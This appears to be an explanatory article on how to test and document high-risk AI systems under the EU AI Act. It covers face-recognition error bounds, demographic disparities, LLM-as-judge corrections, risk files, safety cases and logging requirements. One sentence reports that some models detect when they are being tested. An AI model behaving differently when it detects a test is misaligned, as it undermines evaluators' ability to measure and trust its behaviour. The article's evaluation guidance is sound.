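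A trial at the Welsh port of Holyhead in November 2025 had the same target. According to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*, the cameras scanned about 7,500 faces in eight deployments and produced no incorrect alerts. That puts the upper bound on the rate of incorrect alerts at about 0.04%, well within the target. The first deployment alone would not have been enough. The Home Office's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026) lists only 2,038 faces for it, which gives an upper bound of 0.15%. The combined result assumes that the faces belonged to different travellers, and it applies to watchlists of up to 4,868 people.

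### A test with errors

Now suppose the provider runs 3,000 searches and finds 2 false matches. The observed rate is 0.067%, which is below the limit. The upper bound is the true rate p at which a test of this size would produce two or fewer errors only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ + 3,000p(1 − p)²⁹⁹⁹ + 4,498,500p²(1 − p)²⁹⁹⁸ = 0.05

The three terms are the chances of zero, one and two errors. The solution is about 0.21%, more than twice the limit, so the test does not support the claim. It does not refute the claim either, because a system with a true error rate of 0.05% could easily produce two errors.

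The usual textbook formula adds a multiple of the standard error to the observed rate, which here gives an upper bound of only 0.14%. With no errors, the interval has zero width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that such intervals, which rely on the central limit theorem, work well for language model tests with thousands of examples but are unreliable on small benchmarks. The formula needs a reasonable number of errors as well as a large sample, so even 3,000 searches can be too few when errors are rare.

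With 2 errors, the provider would have needed about 6,300 searches to support the 0.1% claim. The table gives the required test size for different numbers of errors. The last column gives the chance that a system with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the claimed rate, would pass.

| False matches allowed | Searches needed (about) | Chance that the better system passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% |
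| 1 | 4,740 | 32% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% |
| 12 | 19,440 | 82% |

The smallest test would fail this good system about four times in five. To avoid this, a provider can run a larger test or build a system far better than its claim. Certification schemes expect the better system. The FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2024), the rules of an industry certification programme, notes that vendors aim well below the limit because results vary between tests. The programme applies its limit for false rejections to the upper end of an 80% confidence interval, so a vendor cannot pass just because its average happened to fall below the limit.

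The provider has to choose a row before the test. If it plans 2,995 searches, sees an error, extends the test to 4,740 and then, after another error, to 6,300, it gets three chances to pass. For a system exactly at the limit, this raises the chance of a wrongful pass from 5% to about 9%.

All of these figures are for testing whether the error rate is below a limit. Estimating the rate itself takes more data. By the rule of thirty, which Iyer also explains, a test needs about 30 errors for 90% confidence that the true rate is within 30% of the measured rate. At an error rate of 0.1%, that takes about 30,000 searches.

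### Separate results for each group

A provider that claims a rate of 0.1% for each of eight demographic groups, such as women and men in four age bands, needs eight tests. If no errors occur, these take 8 × 2,995 = 23,960 searches. The provider does not need a stricter confidence level for each test, because the system has to pass all eight. If any group has a rate above the limit, the system still has at most a 5% chance of passing. In practice, 23,960 searches is a minimum, because even a system with a true rate of 0.01% in every group, ten times better than claimed, would get through all eight tests without an error only 9% of the time.

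An average over all groups takes much less testing than a separate result for each group, but it can hide a failure in one of them. At one of the match thresholds the National Physical Laboratory examined, the overall false match rate implied by its results was about 1 in 1,900 for a watchlist of 18,000, well within the police guidance. For Black women, the implied rate was 0.267%, or about 1 in 375. The laboratory judged the software not equitable at that threshold and list size.

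At a stricter threshold, the laboratory reached the opposite conclusion from much less evidence. Only 7 false matches remained, involving 3 of the 401 volunteers, and the differences between groups were no longer statistically significant, so the software counted as equitable under the laboratory's criteria. The laboratory acknowledges in its report that there were too few alerts to reveal demographic variation. For Black women and a list of 18,000, the results imply a rate of 0.083% with an equally large standard error, which is compatible with a rate well above 0.1%. A criterion of "no significant difference" becomes easier to meet as the test gets smaller, so it is a poor substitute for showing that each group is within the limit.

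BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported that eight of the ten false alerts from the Metropolitan Police's system in London involved people from Black ethnic backgrounds. The force described this as a very small sample with no statistically significant imbalance. Ten cases can be enough to show a large difference. If 40% of the people scanned were Black, eight or more out of ten would happen by chance about once in 80 times. If half were Black, it would happen about once in 18. A reader therefore needs to know who was scanned and who was on the watchlist, because the make-up of both groups affects who gets false matches.

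### Searches that are not independent

The calculation assumes that each search is an independent chance of an error. The National Physical Laboratory test had 3,988 recognition opportunities, but they came from 401 people, most of whom walked past the cameras about ten times. Someone who resembles a person on the watchlist will probably do so on every walk, so the test supports a 0.1% claim less strongly than 3,988 independent searches would. The published group averages imply that one woman accounted for five of the seven false matches.

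The laboratory allowed for this by calculating a rate for each person and then averaging those rates. Its standard error for the overall rate is 0.13 percentage points, about twice what 3,988 independent searches would give. The test therefore provides about as much information on false matches as 1,000 independent searches. A provider that entered 3,988 in the formula would greatly overstate its evidence.

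Comparing every person in a test with every other person creates the same problem. The FIDO Alliance programme tests a false acceptance rate of 1% with 25 people at its basic level, and a rate of 0.01% with 245 people at a higher level. These numbers fit the rule of three if each pair of people counts as a trial. 25 people form 300 pairs and 245 people form 29,890, and three divided by those numbers is 1% and 0.01%. But each person is in many pairs, and Iyer warns that the rule of thirty has no mathematical justification when a test reuses the same people. The pairs still provide evidence, but less than the same number of independent trials would.

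At the basic level, vendors must also attest to a false acceptance rate of at most 1 in 10,000. The laboratory's independent test covers only a rate of 1 in 100, but a buyer could easily think the laboratory had confirmed the vendor's figure.

### Leaked test data and unfamiliar people

A system may do well on a test because it was trained on some of the test data. Suppose the provider reports 3,000 searches with no errors, and an inspector discovers that 1,000 of the faces were also in the training data. The other 2,000 searches are only enough to support a limit of 0.15%, so the claim fails even though nobody has found a false match. The records of the 1,000 searches may be accurate, but they are not evidence of how the system performs on faces that were not in its training data.

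Reusing a test set makes leaks more likely. The National Physical Laboratory tested Corsight's software in 2026 on videos and photographs that the Metropolitan Police had collected in 2022 to evaluate a product from NEC. There is no indication that Corsight trained on them. But each reuse is another chance for copies to spread, and developers can also adjust a product to a known test without training on it. The FIDO Alliance rules for software-only products address leaks by giving the testing laboratory exclusive access to the product during the test and barring the vendor from receiving or keeping the test images.

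The people in a test may also differ from those the system will be used on. The volunteers in the 2022 recordings came from acting agencies and the police cadets. They walked past on sunny days and were told not to look down at their phones, and their watchlist photographs dated from the same day. Real watchlists will contain older pictures, and real suspects have reasons to look away. Results varied even in these favourable conditions. At the same threshold, the software recognised 93% of volunteers on the watchlist at Piccadilly Circus on one day and 84% in Oxford Street on another, so the share it missed more than doubled. Part of the gap may come from the different mix of volunteers on each day.

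Police forces apply test results from one setting to another. British Transport Police began a trial of NEC software at London railway stations in February 2026 and cited tests that two other forces had commissioned. The force describes its work as a "unique challenge" because of the railway's transient population. The earlier tests were relevant, but they could not establish the error rate on a station concourse. Regulators have dealt with products whose advertised accuracy did not hold in a new setting (these cases are covered under checks of real claims).

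### A true figure that misleads

Suppose the provider has done everything right. Its system really does detect 99% of wanted people and really does make false matches in 0.1% of searches. One person in 10,000 who passes the camera is on the watchlist. Among a million passers-by there are 100 wanted people, and the system finds 99 of them. It also produces about 1,000 false matches among the other 999,900. Only 99 of roughly 1,099 alerts are correct:

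0.99 × 0.0001 / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999) ≈ 9%

An alert is wrong ten times out of eleven, but a police officer who has heard "99% detection and 0.1% false matches" may well assume that it is almost certainly right. The share of wanted people in the crowd, known as the base rate, affects this result as much as the quality of the software does. The provider cannot know the base rate at every site, but it can publish the share of correct alerts to expect at several base rates.

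The Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* describes a trial, ending in October 2026, in which the force scanned 1,380,882 faces and got 292 alerts, of which 9 were wrong. The force reports the wrong alerts as 0.00065% of all faces scanned. They were about 3% of alerts, a figure that matters more to a person whom an officer stops. That is still a good result. About 97% of alerts were correct, compared with 9% in the example, because the false match rate was far below 0.1%.

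The London station trial had an even lower false match rate but a much worse result. By June 2026 the police had scanned over 330,000 faces and had one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch, a group that campaigns against facial recognition (*1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations*, 2026). The false match rate was about 0.0003%. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) put the later total at more than 500,000 faces, still with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology.

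A figure may also measure the wrong harm. British police search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database with a face recognition program. The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* (2025) reports that the program returned the right person in over 99% of searches in which that person was in the database. That figure does not show how often the program returns somebody when the right person is absent, which matters more to an innocent person. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that in the same evaluation this rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people.

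The Home Office states that the difference occurs in a limited set of circumstances and that trained staff check every result before anyone acts on it. It has also bought a new algorithm. The staff checks may well prevent wrongful investigations, but that is a separate claim that needs its own measurements, such as how often staff reject a false match. *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness in Law Enforcement* (2026) similarly criticises agencies for often evaluating such risks implicitly, without measuring or reporting them.

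Field trials don't show how many wanted people a system misses. The published figures from Western Australia and Holyhead cover wrong alerts, but nobody knows how many wanted people walked past the cameras without triggering an alert. The National Physical Laboratory can measure misses because it knows when each volunteer passed the camera.

### Choosing the best of many runs

A system with a true error rate of exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of completing 2,995 searches without an error. If a provider tests twenty such versions on separate samples, the chance that at least one gets a clean result is 64%. A report on that version could be accurate and still prove very little. One remedy is to choose the version using one set of data and test it once on another.

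Selection can also occur within a single test. The National Physical Laboratory published 17 significance tests for differences between groups and locations, each at the 5% level. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 58%. The tests overlap, so the true figure is somewhat different, and the laboratory says that correcting for this was beyond the scope of its report. The difference it found in detection between ethnic groups, with a p-value of 0.043, could easily be a false alarm. Its finding that false match rates differ by ethnicity at the same lenient threshold, with a p-value below 0.001, is much harder to explain that way.

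A provider can also select a match threshold that suits the results. The laboratory saw no false matches at a setting of 61 or above. A provider that adopted 61 for that reason would need to test that setting on new data, because it would have chosen the setting to fit these 401 people. The FIDO Alliance requires vendors to set the threshold to match the false acceptance rate they claim and to keep it fixed during the test.

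### What language models add

Suppose the provider adds a language model that writes a short note on each alert, comparing the face on camera with the photograph on the watchlist. The provider claims that at most 5% of notes contain an error. Testing this claim is harder than counting false matches because the model may write a correct note on one run and an incorrect note on the next, even for the same alert.

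A single run per alert will miss many occasional failures. If the model describes a particular pair of images wrongly in 10% of runs, the provider needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once (by the same formula as before, ln(0.05) / ln(0.9) = 28.4). Running every alert that often is expensive, so a provider might use one run for most alerts and many for those where a mistake would do the most harm. Repeated runs do not replace new cases. Ten notes on each of 300 alerts give 3,000 notes but only 300 cases, so the provider should calculate an error rate for each alert before averaging, as the National Physical Laboratory did for each person.

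The result also depends on how the request is worded. One officer may ask whether the two pictures show the same man, and another may ask for any differences between them. The provider can collect real requests from officers, choose five wordings before the test and run every alert with each. It should then report the error rate for the worst wording and the share of alerts where the answer changed with the wording. If it tries many wordings and reports only the best, it has again selected its result. Some models also detect when they are being tested, which is mainly a problem for evidence about frontier models.

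Since reading thousands of notes takes a long time, many developers use a second language model to mark them. This grader makes mistakes of its own. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to correct for them with a sample that people have also marked. The sample gives the share of bad notes that the grader catches (s) and the share of good notes that it wrongly flags (f). The true error rate is then:

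(share of notes flagged − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the grader flags 120 of 1,000 notes, catches 90% of bad notes and wrongly flags 8% of good ones. The uncorrected error rate is 12%, and the corrected rate is (0.12 − 0.08) / (0.90 − 0.08), or 4.9%, just within the limit. But if the 8% was measured on only 200 good notes, the true rate of wrong flags could plausibly be from 5% to 13%. The corrected error rate would be 8.2% if that rate were 5%, and zero if it were 12%. Even with 2,000 marked notes, the corrected error rate could still be roughly 3% to 6%, a range that includes values on both sides of the limit. The provider would do better to have people mark all 1,000 notes in the test.

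When a model grades the test, ignoring its errors can make the result misleading. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared several methods for estimating how often one model's answers beat another's. When the grader had a substantial bias, 90% confidence intervals based on its uncorrected verdicts never contained the true value. Intervals from the better correction methods contained it about 90% of the time, as they should.

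*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrections become unstable when the human-marked sample is small, and that a grader's accuracy may differ from one model to another. A correction based on one model's notes may therefore be wrong for the next, so a provider should have people mark a new sample when it changes the model.

An automated grader is rarely enough to support a claim of a very low error rate. If the provider claimed that at most 0.1% of notes were wrong, a grader that wrongly flagged 1% of good notes would raise about 30 false alarms in 3,000 notes, and people would have to read every flagged note. They would also have to know how many bad notes the grader misses. If it catches only 80% of them, a test that finds no errors has to cover 3,744 notes instead of 2,995 to support the same claim.

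### Whether AI tests can be reproducible

A testing standard must be precise enough that two laboratories following it get consistent results. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, explain why this is difficult for AI. The same model can give different outputs for the same input. A laboratory can fix the random seed and the software versions, but the live product may run on different hardware and under changing loads. Small changes in the data can cause large drops in performance, and frequent updates soon make a single test out of date. One general standard also cannot set an acceptable error rate for every use.

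They conclude that standards are still necessary, and propose to redefine reproducibility so that measured properties, such as an error rate, must stay stable under controlled changes, even if two laboratories get different outputs. A laboratory would first take a baseline measurement with fixed seeds and versions, then vary the conditions as they vary in real use, and report confidence intervals and the variation across runs and hardware. The provider would declare which components behave randomly and supply a software environment in which others could rerun the tests. General standards would define these methods, and separate profiles for fields such as medicine or rail transport would set the limits.

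The face identification example shows why a redefinition of this kind is needed. Suppose two laboratories each run 6,300 searches on a system with a true false match rate of 0.05%. One finds 2 false matches and passes the system. The other finds 5, calculates an upper bound of 0.17% and fails it. Neither has made a mistake, and differences of this size are common. Under the proposal, their measurements could count as consistent even though the verdicts differ. A standard would still need a rule for what happens next. If the rule were to pool the results, the total would be 7 false matches in 12,600 searches, with an upper bound of 0.104%, and the system would narrowly fail.

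Biometrics provides some evidence that the task is feasible. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 19795-1:2006* (2006), the British edition of an international standard for biometric testing, already had an annex on the rule of three and on how many comparisons are needed to support a claimed error rate. ISO (2021) describes the current edition as covering tests of whether a system meets specified performance requirements. The National Physical Laboratory followed it. Reproducible standards for AI therefore exist for tasks in which people agree on what counts as an error, and the argument that they are not possible yet is too sweeping. Even for such a task, a test that followed the standard found differences between demographic groups at lenient match thresholds but produced too few false matches to compare the groups at a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used.

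Language models are a harder case. Bisconti and Galisai accept that properties such as bias or the potential for manipulation need families of tests, and that turning these into a precise standard is "inherently difficult". Their white paper proposes a scheme but does not test it on a system or give figures for acceptable variation. If providers can declare their own bounds, they can make almost any test reproducible by declaring wide enough ones. The general method seems sound, but someone other than the provider has to set the bounds.

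Stable results can also be wrong. If the test images leaked into training, every laboratory that reruns the provider's test in the provider's software environment will get the same misleadingly low error rate. The assessor can catch this by running the system on images that the provider has never had.

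## Showing that risks are managed

The tests described so far start from a claim the provider chose to make, but Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider to start from the harm its system could do. The provider must set up, document and maintain a risk management system throughout the AI system's life.

First, the provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use the system as intended. It then estimates and evaluates the risks, and must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as an employer using a tool built for office jobs to rank nurses. After the sale, it has to add any risks it finds in data from real use.

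To manage these risks, Article 9 requires the provider first to remove or reduce them through the system's design "as far as technically feasible". The provider must then control the risks it could not remove, and give deployers the information and, where appropriate, the training to handle the rest. Testing helps the provider find the right measures and must show that the system performs consistently. Finally, someone must judge that the remaining risk from each hazard, and from all of them together, is acceptable, but Article 9 doesn't specify who makes that judgment or what level of risk is acceptable.

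The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or technical information. It clearly includes the risk that a scoring model will mark applicants down for a career gap, but excludes the risk that an employer will discriminate at the interview.

### A list of measures and proof that they work

Many companies keep a risk register, a table that lists each risk with a score for its likelihood and severity and a measure taken against it. A row in the hiring tool's register might be "Bias against career breaks – medium – fairness review completed". This shows that the provider thought of the risk and did something about it, but not whether the tool now disadvantages fewer people with career breaks. These registers also often cover risks to the company, such as fines, while Article 9 concerns risks to other people.

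ISO 14971, the standard for risk management of medical devices, requires checking both that the manufacturer has implemented each risk control measure and that the measure is effective. A screenshot of a changed setting can be enough to show implementation, but showing effectiveness usually requires measurements from before and after the change.

The European drafts for AI leave some room to confuse the two. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft standard prEN 18228, defines verification as confirmation, through objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled, and accepts document review as one source of that evidence. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), adds that verification for fundamental rights hazards can include consultation with affected groups or review by independent experts. Consultation is a good way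 to discover hazards the engineers never considered, but it can't be used to measure how many qualified applicants a program overlooks.

### One hazard from start to finish

In the hiring example, version 3.2 of the tool missed 8% of qualified applicants (80 of 1,000), which was within the provider's limit. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 had an employment gap of a year or more, and that the tool missed 48 of them (24%) but only 32 of the other 800 (4%). The table uses illustrative figures to show how the provider could record this hazard, alongside an unsupported assertion it could have written instead.

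| Step | Entry in the risk file | Assertion that could have replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The model treats months without a job as a sign of a weaker applicant | "Possible bias" |
| Harm | Qualified people who raised children or were ill lose the chance of a job; women are probably affected more often | "Applicants may be treated unfairly" |
| Estimate | Miss rate of 24% with a gap and 4% without; about 800 extra people missed a year | "Likelihood medium, severity medium" |
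| Acceptance criterion | With a gap, miss rate below 10% and at most 5 points above that of other applicants; both 95% intervals within the limits | "Risk reduced as far as possible" |
| Measure | Version 3.3 converts employment dates into months of experience before scoring | "Career gaps are not a ranking factor" |
| Test before and after | 230 of 1,000 missed by version 3.2, 70 of 1,000 by version 3.3 | "Measure implemented and effective" |
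| Remaining risk | A difference of 2.5 points; about 100 extra people missed a year | "Residual risk low" |
| Acceptance | Managing director, by name, with date and reasons | "Approved by management" |
| Signal to reopen | Difference in shortlisting rates 3 points above its level in the test for two months, or a new language model | "We monitor continuously" |

The estimate should give a number of people as well as a rate. If employers run 100,000 applications a year through the tool and the mix stays the same, about 4,000 will come from qualified people with a gap. A miss rate of 24% instead of 4% would keep about 800 more of them off a shortlist. Severity is harder to quantify. For fundamental rights, CEN's draft includes the number of people at risk, whether the harm can be put right, and whether it falls on children or others at disproportionate risk. The harm here would be difficult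 to put right, because a rejected applicant rarely learns that the gap was the reason.

The provider first deleted the field for months out of work, but the tool still missed 31 of the 200 applicants (15.5%) because the model could infer the gap from the dates of each job. At that point, an engineer could have mistakenly written "career gaps are not a ranking factor" in good faith. Converting the dates into months of experience reduced the number missed to 13 (6.5%), but an employer who needs recent experience now has to ask about it separately.

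Even 6.5% was not sufficient evidence, because the provider had used these 200 people to choose between two measures and the sample was so small that the confidence interval reached almost 11%. The provider therefore collected 10,000 new applications, half of them from people with a gap, fixed the acceptance criterion and ran both versions once.

| Result on the new applications | Version 3.2 | Version 3.3 |
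|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants with a gap who were missed | 230 of 1,000 (23%) | 70 of 1,000 (7%) |
| Qualified applicants without a gap who were missed | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 45 of 1,000 (4.5%) |
| Shortlisted applicants who are qualified | 1,730 of 2,620 (66%) | 1,885 of 2,945 (64%) |

Version 3.3 passes. The interval around 7% ends at 8.8%, and the interval around the difference of 2.5 points runs from about 0.5 to 4.5. The new version may be slightly worse for applicants without a gap, and more of the people it shortlists are unqualified. A provider that tested only the group it wanted to help would have missed both effects.

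The managing director's signature shows that a particular person accepted about 100 missed applicants a year, but not that this number is acceptable. The number has to be justified by reasons, preferably ones an outsider can assess, such as a comparison showing that recruiters miss 12% of qualified people with a gap. An outsider can't assess a statement that the number is "in line with our risk appetite".

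The provider uses shortlisting rates to decide when to reopen the file, because employers can count them every month without deciding who was qualified. If the difference in rates between people with and without gaps grows, the provider repeats the test, although this growth doesn't prove that the tool has become worse, since the applicants may have changed.

### What prEN 18228 asks for

The draft standard follows much the same steps. It has clauses on criteria for acceptable risk, the risk management plan and file, analysing hazards and foreseeable misuse, testing, controlling risks, evaluating the remaining risk, and information from the market. The provider must put a written test plan in the risk management file. One annex gives examples of hazards and the harms they can lead to, and another covers how to set criteria for when interference with fundamental rights is acceptable.

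CEN-CENELEC's text requires "objective criteria for risk acceptability but does not specify acceptable risk levels". The provider of the hiring tool would therefore still have to set the limits of 10% and 5 points itself. An annex covers objective evidence for setting the criteria, so a provider can expect to be asked how it chose its limits as well as whether it met them.

The draft standard prEN 18228 is dated May 2026 and has reached the enquiry stage. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German standards institute's entry for the draft, lists a public enquiry period from 11 September to 11 November 2026. If the result is positive, the draft could go straight to publication under the accelerated procedure. Part of it depends on another draft, prEN 18229-1, which was unfinished in July. Providers can use prEN 18228 as a checklist now, but its wording may change and it gives no presumption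 of conformity.

### What a management system certificate covers

EN 18286:2026 sets requirements for the organisation's quality management system, which is mandatory under Article 17 of the Act. In CEN's October 2025 draft, "quality" means compliance with the regulatory requirements, whereas ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, also includes customers' expectations.

Under that draft, the provider must document a compliance strategy that covers the quality system itself, the Section 2 requirements, data management, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. The provider must also select and document the measures it will use to demonstrate compliance with each requirement. Further clauses cover verification and validation, suppliers, changes to the system and nonconformities. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* lists the details that Article 17 adds, including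 test procedures before, during and after development and how often the provider must carry them out.

An example in the draft shows the limits of such a standard. A company that makes AI fall detectors may rely on a technical solution it developed itself, based on its own in-depth risk assessment. An auditor can confirm that the company made the assessment, chose the solution and kept the records, but somebody has to test the detector to find out whether it notices an elderly man slipping in the shower.

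A certificate against EN 18286 shows that an auditor examined the provider's processes, probably by sampling records, and found that they matched the standard at the time. A company with working procedures is more likely to file its failed tests, retest after an update and pass complaints on to someone who can act on them. But two certified companies could sell hiring tools with miss rates of 7% and 24% for people with career gaps, and both certificates would be correct, because a company can follow the standard and carefully record a high miss rate.

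An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has the same limit, and it gives no presumption of conformity. Smith points out that a harmonised standard may not leave arbitrary decisions to the provider, but ISO/IEC 42001 lets the provider select from a list of controls. The certificate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which controls the provider selected.

Sellers can easily blur the difference between a compliant quality management system and a compliant AI system. The catalogue text for CEN's draft promotes the standard as a way to show regulators and customers that an organisation's AI systems "meet legal and safety benchmarks". Under the Act's internal control procedure, however, the provider verifies its quality management system and then separately examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the Section 2 requirements.

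### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that explains why the evidence shows a system is safe. A risk file may not explain this, even if it contains a measurement for every hazard. A safety case starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and links each to evidence. Nuclear, rail and offshore oil companies have used safety cases for decades, and frontier AI developers now make related arguments in their risk reports. The University of York's *SACE*, a guide for autonomous systems, offers patterns of argument that engineers can adapt to their own systems.

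For the hiring tool, the main claim could be that version 3.3 does not put qualified applicants with career gaps at an unacceptable disadvantage. This depends on at least four smaller claims: that the test applications resemble real ones, that the recruiters correctly identified who was qualified, that the miss rates are within the limits, and that employers will use the tool as tested. The provider measured only the third, and writing out the argument makes it easier to see how much depends on the other three.

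Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a specific reason why a claim might be false. A good safety case lists each defeater next to the claim it threatens, along with the check that would resolve it and the result of that check.

| Doubt | Claim it threatens | Check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model may infer a gap from phrases such as "returning to work" | The measure removes the hazard | Delete such phrases from 500 applications and compare the decisions | Answered: 3 decisions changed |
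| Employers may raise the cut-off from 70 points to 80 | Employers use the tool as tested | Repeat the test at 80 | Accepted: miss rate too high, so the provider limits the claim to 70 |
| The recruiters may themselves mark down people with gaps | The recruiters correctly identified who was qualified | Have other recruiters judge 400 rejected applications with the dates hidden | Open |

The third doubt could overturn the result. The new test set contained 4,000 applicants with gaps whom the recruiters had judged unqualified. Suppose the other recruiters review 400 of these, all also rejected by the tool, and find that 4 are qualified. If the tool rejected all 4,000 and the same share of them are qualified, it missed 40 more qualified people. The miss rate is then 110 of 1,040, or 10.6%, which is over the limit. Because this estimate is based on only 4 applicants, the true miss rate could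 plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 16%. The provider would have to check more applications or give up the claim, even though every entry in its risk file was accurate.

### Automated driving under the UN rules

New United Nations rules for automated driving systems make a safety case part of vehicle approval. They cover systems that perform the whole driving task in defined conditions, including those that let the driver look away on a motorway. The manufacturer must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the manufacturer does this with a safety management system and a documented safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence, which an authority or designated assessor reviews.

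The rules combine this with other evidence. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists audits of the safety management system, simulation, track tests, trials on real roads and continuous monitoring after deployment. Simulators must also meet credibility criteria. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, adds that no single validation method is sufficient.

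Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car will stop for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van. An audit can confirm that the manufacturer's engineers have a procedure for finding such situations. The authority can then check whether the list of situations includes small children, whom the van hides completely. A simulator can repeat the scene thousands of times at different speeds, and a track test can show whether the simulated braking distances match those of a real car. After approval, the manufacturer must report significant safety events, which may involve a situation that was not on the list.

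Fixed tests play a smaller part in the new rules for automated driving than in older vehicle rules. In March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the new rules said they rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The reason, according to the European Union's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles on EUR-Lex, is that automated driving is so complex that the manufacturer's documentation has to supplement the tests.

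This places a heavy burden on whoever reads the documentation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal that each safety case be tailored to its system and assessed on its own merits, so an authority cannot simply compare it with a model answer. Countries that apply the binding regulation also recognise one another's approvals, so everyone else relies on the approving authority's judgment of the argument. When Switzerland asked whose competence the draft regulates, the British representative replied that the requirement applies only to that authority.

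The UN's vehicle forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026 in two forms. One is a non-binding template for countries such as the United States and China to turn into their own law. The other is a binding regulation, provisionally numbered 185, for the European Union, Japan and others that approve vehicle types before sale. UN News expected the rules to enter into force within about a month, but the treaty procedure for the regulation takes longer. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July, and they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will enter into force around 30 January 2027, so no manufacturer can yet have an approval under it.

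### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who have to argue that a system is safe look for supporting evidence and tend to overlook or explain away contrary evidence. A long, well-organised document can then increase people's confidence in the system without making it safer.

The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case, completed only the year before, had missed the serious design flaws that led to the fire. The people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for thirty years, so they ended up documenting what they already believed.

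Defenders of safety cases reply that this one was badly made. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, and he proposed calling them "risk cases" so that their writers would look for dangers. Leveson's own remedy was to have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, and listing defeaters is one way to do this. A fixed set of tests has a similar weakness, because somebody has to think of a hazard before anyone can test for it.

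The reply is fairly convincing for vehicles, where an outside authority examines the manufacturer's scenarios and accidents can reveal flaws in the argument. It is weaker for a hiring tool under internal control, because nobody outside the company has to read the file before sale, and there is no visible accident to investigate when a qualified applicant never hears back. The provider would have to arrange for someone to challenge its argument. It could give the 10,000 applications to a reviewer who had no part in building the tool, allow two weeks to look for any group with a miss rate above 10%, and then file everything the reviewer tried, including the searches that found nothing.

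## What logs must record and what they can prove

A log is a record of events that a system makes automatically while it runs. An investigator needs one to find out why the hiring tool rejected a particular applicant, or to confirm that the employer was still using the version that passed the tests at the time. A risk file cannot provide this information because it contains what the provider expected and measured before the sale.

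Companies often also use the word "log" for developers' records of their tests and employers' audit trails of staff decisions.

| Record | Example from the hiring tool | What it can show | Main basis in the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of the running system | Version 3.3 gave an application 68 points and left it off the shortlist | What the system did in real use | Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) |
| Test record | Version 3.3 missed 70 of 1,000 qualified applicants with a career gap | How a version performed on chosen data | Annex IV, 2(g) |
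| Audit trail of human decisions | A recruiter read the application and invited the applicant anyway | Who decided, and when | Article 12(3)(d), for remote biometric identification only |

If a provider answers a request for logs with a folder of test results, it shows how its tool handled 10,000 selected applications, but not how it handled the ones employers uploaded. Test records and logs do support each other. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, connects Article 12 with experiment tracking and data versioning, because an engineer who finds a strange output may need to trace it back to the training data. Such tracking is good practice, but Article 12 itself is about what the system records automatically. Test logs and signed test reports belong in the technical documentation.

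The version number connects a log entry to a test report. If the entry identifies version 3.3, a reader can look up that version's miss rate in its test report. Without the number, nobody can tell which test results apply to the logged decision.

### What the Act requires

The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification (broadly, an unplanned change that affects its compliance or intended purpose). They must also support the provider's monitoring after sale and the deployer's monitoring of daily operation.

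Article 12 does not list any fields that a hiring tool or a credit scoring system has to record. It has a minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as live face recognition:

- the start and end date and time of each use
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data for which a search led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the results.

If the logs from the Western Australian trial contained only these four minimum items, an inspector could examine the images behind the alerts and question the officers who verified them. The inspector could not calculate what share of scanned faces triggered an alert, because the list does not include the number of faces scanned. It also omits the match threshold, the software version and the officers' conclusions. The general duty in Article 12(2) probably covers the threshold and the version, since it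 is hard to trace how a system functioned without them, but the provider has to work that out.

Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the intended purpose, and for at least six months unless other Union or national law provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows no change to either article.

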